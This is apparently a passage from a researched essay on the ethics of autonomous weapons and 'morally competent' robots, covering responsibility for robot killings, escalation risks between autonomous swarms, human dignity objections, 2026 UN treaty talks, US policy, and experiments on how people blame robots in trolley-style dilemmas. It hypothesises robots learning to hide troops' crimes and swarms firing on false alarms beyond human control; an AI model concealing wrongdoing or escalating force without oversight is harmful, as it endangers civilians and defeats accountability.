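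This answers the third premise well when the officer could have foreseen the danger, but less clearly when the robot has passed every test and then does something nobody expected. For these cases Simpson and Müller use the idea of a tolerance level, which is how reliable a product ought to be given its benefits, its costs and who bears the risk. If a bridge built to the right standard collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, the deaths are nobody's fault. If the agreed limit for a malaria drug is hallucinations in one patient in a thousand, and the drug stays within that limit, its maker is responsible for the harm but not blameworthy.

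On this account, a robot that kills the wrong person may leave nobody to blame, but the state that deployed it still has to answer for the death, though this may not satisfy the victim's relatives. Simpson and Müller conclude that the moral question is whether the robots distribute the risk of death fairly, and that governments must regulate how manufacturers design and build them. Sparrow himself accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody can justly be held responsible. His argument therefore holds only if robots typically cause such deaths, and a robot built to a strict tolerance level would not.

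Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that responsibility for what autonomous weapons do can be shared along the chain of command, where people at different levels already share responsibility. Anti-radiation missiles, for example, home in on the strongest radio signal they detect and cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If an officer fires one where both are present and it hits a civilian transmitter, the missile has worked as designed and the officer has been negligent.

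Arkin's robot is closer to this missile than to Sparrow's aircraft. People write its rules and set its limits, and it may attack only if someone has accepted responsibility for the mission beforehand. Investigators can start with the officer who accepted responsibility, though a charge against that officer may be unfair if the officer had no way of knowing that the perception system was faulty. A weapon that kept learning in the field would be closer to Sparrow's case. By 2016 Sparrow suspected that his argument depended on a richer kind of autonomy than many planned weapons would have, and he acknowledged that some of them simply carry out their commanders' intentions.

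### Punishing the robot

In The Gradient's essay on punishing robots, Zac Cogley instead rejects Sparrow's fourth premise. He proposes "machine guilt", a painless internal state that would register that the robot had done wrong and how seriously, and would then change how the robot judged similar actions in future. He argues that human guilt partly serves the same function.

Cogley applies this to Sparrow's example of the bombed column. Suppose the robot attacked on purpose because an enemy unit had recently faked a surrender and inflicted heavy losses on friendly troops. Blaming the robot would have to teach it that one such trick does not justify killing others who surrender. Cogley admits that such robots are a long way off, and he does not expect them to be full moral agents. They would understand right and wrong only within their military task.

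In his view, whether correcting the robot counts as punishment depends on why people think punishment is reasonable. If its purpose is to prevent further crimes, changing the robot's behaviour could achieve much of that. If its purpose is to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve, a robot that feels nothing cannot be punished. Cogley discusses the philosopher John Danaher's worry that people who cannot satisfy their desire for retribution may instead punish a convenient but innocent human, such as a programmer.

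Machine guilt would also depend on who blamed the robot. Fewer than half the troops in the Iraq survey said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. A robot that learned from the approval and anger of such troops might learn to keep quiet about their crimes, or to fire sooner. Someone outside the unit would have to decide which criticism the robot should learn from, and that person would share responsibility for the robot's later actions.

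## Peace researchers' objections to morally competent weapons

A robot could obey the law of war perfectly and still be dangerous to deploy, because that law governs how armies fight and does not address whether a new weapon makes war more likely. Altmann and Sauer (2017) make this objection most fully in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. They considered a code of conduct based on the law of war as an alternative to a ban, and concluded that it would not reduce the danger to stability.

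Jürgen Altmann is a physicist in Dortmund who assesses new military technologies, and Frank Sauer is a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, is its vice chair. Elvira Rosert, also a political scientist, has worked with Sauer on the ethical grounds for a ban.

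### How two lawful swarms could start a war

Some defensive weapons already shoot down missiles and mortar shells without waiting for a person, who would be too slow. They fire at objects in a small, controlled area. Altmann and Sauer are concerned about weapons that would search open country for long periods and attack vehicles, buildings or people. Armies have a reason to leave the operator out of these weapons too, because a radio link delays a robot's response, so it can lose to a robot that acts without an operator.

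Suppose two hostile countries deploy swarms of such robots close to each other during a political crisis. Each swarm must react to signs of an attack within a split second, or it may be destroyed before it can fire. One swarm's software misidentifies sunlight glinting off a wing as a rocket's flame, and the swarm fires. The other swarm, now actually under attack, fires back.

A flawless version of Arkin's ethical governor in both swarms would change little. The swarms would attack only military targets and spare civilians and soldiers who had surrendered, but the two countries would still be at war because of a reflection.

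Arkin partly answers this objection by proposing robots that put their own survival last and wait when they are unsure. A swarm programmed this way might not react to the glint. But in a real attack, it could lose the fight and whatever it was guarding. Commanders therefore have a strong reason to shorten the wait, especially in a crisis.

False alarms become routine when there are many drones. If each of 100 drones mistakes something harmless for an attack once in 10,000 hours (an invented figure), the swarm will make that mistake about every 100 hours. The mistakes matter little as long as a person checks each alarm. During the Cold War, as Altmann and Sauer recall, false warnings of nuclear attack came from sunlight on clouds and from training tapes loaded by accident. People double-checked and held back. They had 10 to 30 minutes if the threat was a ballistic missile, and several hours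 if it was a bomber.

Programs can also escalate without any false alarm. In April 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. For example, if one program always charged 1 per cent less than its rival, and the rival always charged 25 per cent more than the first, each round would raise the price by about 24 per cent, and a $50 book would pass $23.7 million after 62 rounds. Neither program would be malfunctioning, and each rule would be harmless if the other seller set prices by hand.

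One of the booksellers eventually intervened. In the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, circuit breakers suspended high-speed trading. An exchange can impose such a pause on every trader, but no authority can impose one on two hostile states.

These analogies do not show how likely an accidental war between swarms is, and invented crises, such as the five scenarios in Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, cannot show it either. But better evidence would be hard to get in peacetime, since rivals will not let each other test how their secret software interacts. Armies also have their own reasons to keep people involved, because a fast malfunction could kill their troops. Altmann and Sauer accept that the mechanism requires autonomous weapons on both sides.

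The danger is greater where nuclear weapons are involved. Swarms could attack the sensors and antennas that nuclear forces depend on, or help to find submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Even if an attack would probably fail, its possibility would make nuclear powers more nervous. Altmann and Sauer discuss an agreement among the leading powers to keep swarms apart and put nuclear weapons off limits as targets, but doubt that any capable state would accept the loss of military power. That doubt is a strange reason to prefer a complete ban, which would take even more military power from those states. Their better reason is that a ban would also deal with the legal and ethical objections.

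### The race to field them

In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, described how one side's deployment can destabilise an arms competition. The other side responds with its own deployment, which leads the first to deploy still more.

Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to set off a race of this kind because they are comparatively easy to obtain. Nuclear weapons require ores and centrifuges, which export controls can target, whereas autonomous weapons use sensors and software that civilian companies are developing anyway. By 2017 the price of lidar, the laser sensor in many self-driving cars, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Software is also easy to copy and to steal over a network. The number of countries developing armed remote-controlled drones rose from two to ten between 2001 and 2016, and Altmann and Sauer think any such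 country could add some autonomy to its drones.

Moral competence would probably spread more slowly than the weapons. When Altmann and Sauer wrote, the United States and Israel were researching autonomous systems that comply with the law of war. A less scrupulous government or an armed group could finish sooner by leaving out that compliance. The first country to deploy compliant robots might therefore prompt others to deploy robots without this safeguard.

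A country also couldn't easily reassure its rivals by making its robots moral. Altmann and Sauer point out that an autonomous weapon can look identical to a remote-controlled one, and that the difference may be a checkbox on a screen. An ethical governor is just as invisible. It may also be as easy to alter as Winfield's ethical robot was, so a rival would be unwise to assume that the program stayed the same after an inspection.

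American officials have reasoned much as this argument predicts. In 2016 Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only where events moved faster than people could react. He conceded that a competitor with fewer scruples might force the country to reconsider. In 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text cites the speed of future war and adversaries' advances in AI as reasons US forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that the Pentagon also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026.

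A doctrine about what the future may require shows one side preparing because the other might, although it is not a deployed weapon. The argument supports an agreement that binds all the rival countries. It does not imply that one country should give up autonomous weapons while its rivals carry on.

### Wars that cost the attacker less

Governments, especially democratic ones, suffer politically when their soldiers die. Altmann and Sauer welcome anything that keeps soldiers out of danger, but they argue that reducing this political harm makes governments more willing to attack. They cite Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who said that drones make it easier for states to use deadly force on other states' territory.

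Moral competence could strengthen this effect. Civilian deaths also reduce a government's support at home and among its allies. If its robots reliably spared civilians, the government would lose another reason for restraint, although each attack would do less harm.

Bombers, cruise missiles and remote-controlled drones already protect the attacker's soldiers, and a ban on autonomy would leave all of them in use. Altmann and Sauer's evidence comes largely from remote-controlled drones, so it cannot by itself show what autonomy adds. They argue that autonomy makes possible cheap swarms that are hard to detect and stop. In October 2016 the US Department of Defense demonstrated a swarm of 103 small Perdix drones, a type it planned to 3D-print in large batches. A swarm that can attack from many directions at once gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. Altmann and Sauer concede that none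 of these features is radically new on its own, and that a low price does not necessarily make a government more likely to use a weapon.

Peace researchers also cite war games as confirmation that leaders use force with unmanned systems in situations where they would hesitate to send crewed ones. War games are better evidence than an analogy, but their players do not face voters or real deaths. The objection also depends on the assumption that governments already attack too readily. If governments sometimes fail to stop a massacre because they fear losing soldiers, unmanned systems would do some good by reducing that risk.

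The war in Ukraine shows a limit to the argument. A Reuters report in The Straits Times gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties. So where both armies have drones, unmanned weapons have not kept the loss of soldiers' lives low. The worry about wars in which a state loses few of its own soldiers applies mainly when a strong state attacks one that cannot strike back, whereas runaway escalation requires two well-armed sides.

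### Human dignity

Another objection is that killing by machine violates human dignity, and it does not depend on predictions about crises or arms races. Heyns told the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people, because they lack morality and mortality. Asaro had argued a year earlier that a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether it is justified. In both accounts, an enemy soldier is owed at least the attention of someone who understands what it means to end a life, so a machine that sorts him into a category and fires treats him as an object, even if he is a lawful target.

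Artillery shells do not understand death either, and gunners rarely see the people they hit. Defenders of the objection can answer that a gun crew decides to shell a certain place at a certain time. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. In that case, nobody has decided that the particular person it kills should die. The same is true of a landmine, so anyone who accepts this answer should also object to mines laid only against soldiers.

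The objection also applies to some weapons with a human in the loop. An operator who approves a target every 45 seconds gives each person on the list very little thought. If dignity requires real consideration of each person, a rule that a human must approve each target would not protect it.

The objection from dignity is harder to defend if robots would save lives. A villager who had to choose would probably prefer the weapon less likely to kill her by mistake, whether or not it could understand her death. Someone who treats dignity as absolute has to accept that some people may die who would have lived if robots had done the fighting. Most critics can avoid that conclusion for now by doubting that robots would make fewer mistakes, but then their objection again depends on the state of the technology.

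Rosert and Sauer argued in a 2019 article, *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, that campaigners should put human dignity first. Campaigners had relied heavily on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters. That claim becomes weaker as sensors improve, and it implies that a machine that could tell them apart would be acceptable. The dignity argument covers soldiers as well as civilians and does not depend on how good the sensors are.

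Dignity also has a disadvantage as a basis for a treaty. Governments can count dead civilians, but they disagree about what dignity requires, so a state that values autonomous weapons can deny that they violate it. The dangers to stability give such a state a self-interested reason to accept limits. Sauer (2021) uses both grounds in *Stepping back from the brink*, arguing that the strategic and ethical risks together outweigh the military benefits.

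Malle's kind of moral competence would not answer the objection. A robot could store a norm against killing, weigh it and explain its decision without understanding what death is. If Semler is right that moral understanding does not require consciousness, some future machine might understand enough to answer part of Heyns's objection. Asaro would still object, because he requires a human being to make the decision.

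### Does research on moral machines make the weapons respectable?

Other critics distrust the research itself. They suspect that the promise of moral machines weakens the case for a ban, because a government can say it is too early to ban a weapon whose faults engineers are about to correct. If arms makers also help write the ethical tests, they may write tests their own products can pass.

The main example is ASIMOV, DARPA's programme of ethical benchmarks. The New Republic reports that DARPA's 2024 budget request included $5 million for the programme, with $22 million to follow in 2025. According to several unnamed sources, DARPA split the work into small awards, some of which went to the weapons makers RTX (formerly Raytheon) and Lockheed Martin. A philosopher from a rejected team compared the news to a headline in the satirical paper *The Onion*, because the company that will make the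 weapons had received money to work out their ethics. Asaro, who had not applied, was less surprised. Asked whether he worried that contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, he said they do so anyway.

If the sources are right, this is a conflict of interest. An arms maker gains from a test that is easy to pass and has little reason to reward a weapon for refusing orders. That is a reason to check the benchmarks, but it does not prove that anyone has skewed them. The philosopher who complained had also lost the competition, which is a reason to look for other evidence, though the complaint may still be right. The New Republic also suggests that the small awards may mean DARPA's leaders expect the research to fail, but this is a guess. An agency might equally split the money to compare several approaches.

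Jeremy Davis, a philosopher who also applied, fears that soldiers will excuse a killing by saying the computer told them to do it. A certificate that a system had passed an ethics test would make the excuse more tempting. This too is a prediction, but a plausible one, since people readily defer to machines.

The Navy programme gives some support to the claim that research weakens the case for a ban, since Bello hoped to move the discussion from whether anyone should build machines for moral situations to how to build them. It is doubtful that he and others succeeded. In votes on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly, 161 states supported a resolution in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026, while the wording moved from urging states to finish their preparatory work to calling for negotiations. If the promise of moral machines were eroding support for rules, one would expect some decline.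 The promise may still matter inside the few governments that oppose a treaty, including the United States, which pays for much of the research. But the United States has other reasons to oppose a treaty, and nobody has shown that this one was decisive.

There is also a good case for research on moral competence. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. She said she was not claiming that the agency thinks one can. If a careful attempt failed, that would help opponents of these weapons, because they could cite a documented limit instead of a philosophical claim. The people interviewed for the article, including some critics, were glad that the military was considering ethics at all.

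Lawmakers also need technical knowledge to write enforceable rules, and Altmann and Sauer's own plan for verifying a ban depends on it. Inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a weapon is autonomous, so Altmann and Sauer propose that each weapon carry a "glass box", a secure recorder of the data that passes between the system and its human operators. If one state suspected another of letting a weapon choose its own targets, it could request the records, which the accused state would give to an international organisation in encrypted form. Investigators could then check whether a person had made the decision. Engineers who have built systems that log the reasons for each decision, as Arkin's governor does, could help design such a recorder. This is an argument for doing the research in public with independent reviewers, but not for letting arms makers assess their own work.

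### The treaty talks in 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, through separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Altmann and Sauer prefer the laser protocol, added in 1995, as a precedent because it prohibited a military use in advance without restricting the technology itself. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new protocol.

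A group of government experts spent three years on what an agreement might contain. Its chair told a United Nations preparatory committee that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, without deciding whether the agreement should be legally binding. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention.

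In October, 163 states backed the call for negotiations in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five that voted against it: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Such resolutions are not binding.

The convention's review conference, which meets every five years, followed in Geneva from 16 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference instead ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Some delegations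 had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The experts may now draft an instrument and recommend whether it should bind states. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The prohibition on targeting people would apply regardless of a robot's moral competence.

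Two more years of talks may produce only what the most reluctant state will accept. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for a separate process that does not require unanimous consent. Supporters could agree on stricter rules, but the countries most likely to build these weapons could stay out. Such a treaty might still express a shared view of human dignity, but it would do little to prevent two swarms from starting a war if neither owner had signed it.

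### What the US directive requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, though people often describe it as a ban. The misunderstanding may have begun with the limits that the 2012 version set on semi-autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a review of such weapons. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. A commander who activates a weapon in a chosen area, knowing how it behaves, might meet the human judgment requirement without approving any individual target.

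In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The military would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. These records would resemble Altmann and Sauer's glass box, but they would serve American oversight rather than foreign inspectors. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The only use of autonomy and AI that the draft categorically prohibits is deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

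The directive may be changing. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum of June 2026 as an order to adopt AI faster in intelligence and war. The memorandum also called for new policy. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, the Pentagon had 90 days to update its rules on autonomy in weapons. Since the Pentagon wrote those rules, it can loosen them without the consent of Congress or other countries, unless Congress first makes them law.

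## How people judge robots that face moral choices

Even when a government has decided that an army or a hospital may use a robot, the people who work beside it decide for themselves whether to trust, obey or blame it. Malle and Scheutz define moral competence by what people expect of one another, so people's reactions to robots help show whether their research programme can set aside the question of whether robots are moral agents. The Tufts HRI Lab planned to use findings about these reactions to design its robots' appearance as well as their software.

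### The 2015 prediction

In 2015 Malle and Scheutz predicted the conditions under which people would treat a robot as a moral agent, meaning something that people can blame and that has obligations and some rights. The robot would have to seem to have a system of norms and at least one of the other four elements of moral competence, such as a moral vocabulary, but it would not have to seem conscious.

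This condition is easy to meet, since taken literally it only requires that a robot appear to have norms and use the word "unfair" correctly. A direct test would show some people a robot that only has norms and others a robot that can also explain itself. In the main experiments, participants are instead told about a robot that is already making a moral decision and asked how much blame it deserves. This tests only one part of the prediction, that people will blame such a robot at all.

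### One miner or four

Most of these experiments adapt the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first published comparison of how people judge a human and a robot in such a case. Its two online experiments had 316 participants in total.

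In the version of the story the team kept using, a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is checking the rails in a coal mine when a train carrying four miners loses its brakes. If the train stays on its track, it will hit a wall and kill all four. The repairman or robot can switch it to a side rail, where it will kill one miner who is wearing a headset against the noise. Each participant reads about one agent and one decision, says whether the decision was morally wrong, and rates on a slider how much blame the agent deserves.

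In a 2015 study, people expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice one miner to save four. They also blamed the robot more than the human for letting the four die. Later papers differ on which choice drew more blame for the robot. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About* (2016), reported that people blamed the robot more for doing nothing than for switching the train. Starr, Malle and Williams, in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), reported that people blamed both the robot and the human more for switching the train. In both accounts, doing nothing protected the robot from blame less than it protected the human.

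The 2016 study added drawings to find out what kind of robot people had in mind. Participants saw a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary AI, and the text for the two robots was identical. The three experiments had 633, 941 and 423 participants. The table gives the blame for sacrificing the one miner minus the blame for doing nothing, so a negative number means people blamed the agent more for doing nothing.

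| Experiment | Human | Mechanical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1, neutral wording | +20.1 | −7.4 |
| 2 | +18.1 | +13.4 |
| 3, text only (robot not pictured) | +30.7 | 0 |
| 3, with a picture | +17.7 | −5.1 |

The contrast in the first experiment disappeared when the wording drew attention to the single miner. The second experiment did not replicate the contrast, and Malle and Scheutz reported this openly before running the third. The third experiment produced borderline evidence. They give a p-value of 0.031 for the text-only comparison, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but that figure fits a one-sided test. The more usual two-sided test gives about 0.06. The comparison with pictures gave 0.08.

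Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that people treat only mechanical-looking robots differently from humans. In the first experiment, people blamed the humanoid robot 10.3 points more for acting than for doing nothing, which resembles the pattern for humans. But the direct comparison between the humanoid and mechanical robots was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), so the experiment did not establish that appearance affected people's judgments. People also blamed the stationary AI more for acting than for doing nothing, which is odd if a human appearance is what matters. Malle and Scheutz had no ready explanation for this.

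### A missile strike and a child

Responses to the mine dilemma suggest that people want machines to be more utilitarian than humans, but an experiment about a missile strike suggests the opposite. *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, uses a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Terrorists are preparing a suicide bombing, and military and legal commanders have approved a missile strike on them, but the missile would endanger a child. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

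The first experiment had 720 participants, but the analysis included only those who accepted that a machine could make a moral decision. More of them thought it wrong for the human pilot to cancel (26 per cent) than to launch (15 per cent), while more thought it wrong for the two machines to launch (28 per cent) than to cancel (20 per cent). Blame followed the same pattern. Launching the missile corresponds to sacrificing the one miner, because it endangers one person to save many. People were relatively lenient here towards a machine that refused the sacrifice, although they were relatively hard on such a machine in the mine dilemma.

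The researchers ran two further experiments, with 549 and 556 participants, to find the reason. When asked what the agent should do, participants supported launching at almost the same rate for the AI (83.1 per cent), the drone (80.0 per cent) and the pilot (83.0 per cent). People therefore seemed to apply the same norm to all three. Malle and colleagues think the difference in blame comes from the excuses that people allow. A pilot follows orders by launching and defies them by cancelling, but people may not see a machine as part of the chain of command.

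To test this explanation, the researchers gave the pilot full authority to decide. People blamed an ordinary pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching, but they blamed a pilot with full authority only 8.5 points more. The change fits the explanation, though it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). If the explanation is right, people's judgement of a military robot will depend on its place in the hierarchy as well as on what it does.

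### Replications and other countries

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues reported the largest later test in 2025, in *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma*. It comprised 13 studies with 7,670 participants, some of them in Japan. People held humans and robots to broadly similar norms, but they reliably blamed a robot more than a human for failing to sacrifice one person for several. The researchers suspected that people sympathise with a human who faces an impossible choice but not with a robot, though their evidence for this was mixed. If the pattern extends to rescue work, people may judge a robot medic that drives past the wounded Marine more harshly than a human medic who does the same.

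Other research finds larger differences between the standards people apply to humans and to machines. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites over 80 randomised experiments from which researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. In *Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents*, participants rated the sacrifice as more permissible than inaction for both a humanoid robot and an automated system. Kneer and Viehoff reported in 2025 that people's standards for humans and AI can differ, and called this a "value fork".

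The type of dilemma also affects how people judge AI. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes three experiments by Yuyan Zhang and colleagues. When the choice was whether to divert a trolley, participants judged an AI more harshly than a human, whichever option it chose. When saving the group meant pushing someone off a footbridge, they condemned the push about as harshly whether an AI or a human did it.

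Part of the disagreement arises because the same person can give different answers when asked what a robot should do, whether its action was permissible, and how much blame it deserves. Malle and Scheutz (2021) conclude in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives* that people impose the same norms on humans and machines when asked how each should decide. An engineer who wants to know what a robot ought to do in the mine should rely mainly on answers about what it should do, because blame also depends on excuses and sympathy. Even then, the engineer would learn only what people want in that particular story.

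### When a robot protests

In a 2014 experiment, Briggs and Scheutz studied what people do as well as what they say. Participants ordered a small humanoid robot to knock down towers of cans. For some, the robot objected to one of the orders and acted distressed. These participants were less likely to finish the task than those whose robot obeyed quietly, and they felt less comfortable giving the order.

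Two follow-up studies examined what makes a robot's protest effective. Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, compared a small humanoid robot with a non-humanoid one and found that the robot's shape had no significant effect on what people did or how much agency they attributed to it. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, in *When Robots Object*, found that a protest in words can work even if the robot doesn't speak them aloud.

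People may drop an order when a robot objects because they take the objection as a sign that the order is a mistake, because they find the robot's distress unpleasant, or because they suspect that the experimenter wants them to stop. Only the first reason resembles listening to a moral argument. Distress might also lead people to drop a good order, so it is useful only if the robot objects to the right orders.

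### A question that weakens a norm

A robot can unintentionally influence people's morals. As the example of punching "the student" showed, a robot that asks which person its user means seems willing to punch one of them. Experiments before 2020 found that after watching such an exchange, people thought the robot would find the act more permissible and also found it more permissible themselves. Jackson and Williams consider the second effect more worrying.

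Jackson and Williams tested their improved software by showing 80 people in the United States videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot. A man arrives at an empty office, says he deserves a bonus for being the only one at work, and tells the robot to steal the cash box. In one video the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other it replies that it cannot steal either box because stealing is forbidden. Participants only watched, because the researchers thought it unethical to make people request something they believed to be immoral.

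Those who saw the refusal rated the theft as less permissible. The data were 18.7 times as likely if the refusal lowered the rating than if it made no difference (a Bayes factor of 18.7). There was far stronger evidence, with a Bayes factor of about 12,900, that the refusal changed people's view of what the robot itself considered permissible. People also thought the robot that refused was more intelligent, although its English was clumsy.

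The two videos differ in more than the question, because the robot that refuses also says twice that stealing is forbidden. This reminder alone could explain the result. A third group whose robot made no reply would have shown whether the question weakens the norm or the refusal strengthens it. Jackson and Williams claim only that their robot reinforced the norm or at least avoided weakening it.

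Earlier research also found that people like a robot less if its refusal is too harsh for the offence. Malle and Scheutz expected people to regard robots as low in status, and advised that robots should sometimes withhold criticism unless safety is at stake.

### Moral advice from robots

Starr and colleagues reused the mine scenario but left the decision to the repairman, who quickly asks a human or robot assistant for an opinion. If people blame robots for inaction and humans for action, it is unclear whether a robot should recommend what people would expect a robot to do or what would bring the least blame on the repairman.

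In a study of 555 people, a robot that advised switching the train received an average blame rating of 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 3.3 for a human who gave the same advice. For advising the repairman to do nothing, the robot received 5.3 and the human 3.4. People trusted both kinds of adviser more if they recommended saving the four. They considered a robot that gave this advice more capable and reliable than a human who did. They still rated robots lower on moral trust, which covers ethics and sincerity.

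In this case a robot would do best to recommend the sacrifice, but that is not a reason to build robots that always favour saving more people. The participants may simply have thought that saving four miners was right. A robot that chose its advice to protect its reputation would also be a poor adviser, even if people trusted it.

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when there was a risk of collateral damage. An AI's advice changed their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when an AI supported them, whether it was aggressive or cautious. The Australian Army Research Centre, which also used simulated decisions about lethal force, warns that people may give no weight to an AI system's advice. Designers therefore can't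 assume that soldiers will listen to a morally competent robot, or that those who listen will still feel responsible for the result.

### Who accepts a robot as a target of blame

In each of the main experiments, a large minority of participants refused to blame a machine. They wrote, for instance, that it had no moral compass or that its programmers were responsible.

| Experiment | Agent | Participants who rejected it as a target of blame or a moral agent |
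|---|---|---|
| Mine, 2016, experiment 1 | Robots and AI | 35.5% |
| Mine, 2016, experiment 2 | Robots and AI | 32.5% |
| Mine, 2016, experiment 3 | Robots and AI | 23% |
| Missile strike, experiment 1 | AI | 29% |
| Missile strike, experiment 1 | Autonomous drone | 51% |
| Moral advice, 2021 | Robot | 38.9% |

Malle and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that about two thirds of people readily accept the idea of a future moral robot. "Readily" is too strong, because the researchers count everyone who doesn't explicitly object as accepting the robot, including participants who answer by moving a slider without much thought.

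Leaving out people who object to blaming a robot can also change the results. In the advice experiment, the remaining participants blamed robots more than humans, with average ratings of about 4.7 and 3.3. People who reject a robot as a target of blame often set the slider to zero. If the 38.9 per cent who objected had all been counted as zeros, the robot's average would have been roughly 2.9, below the human's. So the finding that people blame robot advisers more holds only among those willing to blame a robot.

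People who do accept robots as targets of blame give reasons that support the 2015 prediction. They mention the number of people saved, whether the act was permissible and whether the agent had a choice, just as they do for humans. This suggests that they are not using "blame" merely to identify a cause, as people do when they blame the weather. In the third mine experiment, participants thought that robots have very little capacity for fear, pain or pleasure, and only a moderate capacity for things such as self-control and thought. Yet most did not reject robots as targets of blame. Many ordinary people evidently do not share Véliz's view that a moral agent must be able to feel.

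### Stories on a screen

Nearly all of this evidence comes from judgments of imagined events, because researchers cannot stage a fatal accident. Participants have never met the robot, and they risk nothing when they move a slider after a few minutes. In the first missile experiment, they received 35 cents for a task of about three and a half minutes. In the first mine experiment of 2016, about a quarter failed one of two attention checks. The samples were mostly American and recruited online. Dilemmas in which somebody must die are also a poor guide for care robots, which usually face problems like a patient refusing medication.

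Some evidence comes from real encounters. Besides the work on protest, Malle and Scheutz cite an experiment in which people blamed a humanoid robot they had met. They also describe a robot in a nursery that toddlers at first treated very differently from other children but treated as a peer after a few months. Adults may change in the same way, or may lose patience with a robot that keeps making mistakes. Longer studies have begun. In one, 62 US military cadets worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months before facing a dilemma.

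Most of the mine and missile experiments also predate everyday use of large language models. Participants in 2016 had to rely on films to imagine an advanced robot. People who have since seen an AI system apologise fluently and then repeat its mistake may be more willing to blame a machine, or much less willing.

### From blamed to blameworthy

The critics' main objection is that people can blame something that does not deserve it, and better experiments would not remove this objection. A man who kicks a vending machine for keeping his money is blaming it, though the machine has done nothing wrong. If moral agency requires feeling, remorse or acting for the right reasons, a survey can measure how many people think a robot has these things, but it cannot show whether the robot has them.

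Malle and colleagues accept part of this, since they allow that there may not yet be robots that people can "reasonably" blame. Elsewhere, Malle and Scheutz give public opinion a larger role, calling ordinary people "the likely arbiters" of whether a machine's life-and-death decisions are acceptable. In a draft of the same chapter, Scheutz and Malle propose using results on how people judge robots to inform moral and legal requirements for them. Public opinion is a sensible guide to which robots people will tolerate, but if it were the standard for which robots are acceptable, the answer could depend on a popular prejudice or a charming design.

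Coeckelbergh's argument from appearances would give these findings more weight. But the pattern of blame varied with the robot's picture, a few words about the victim and the label "autonomous", and few people would say that a robot's picture changes its responsibility for a death.

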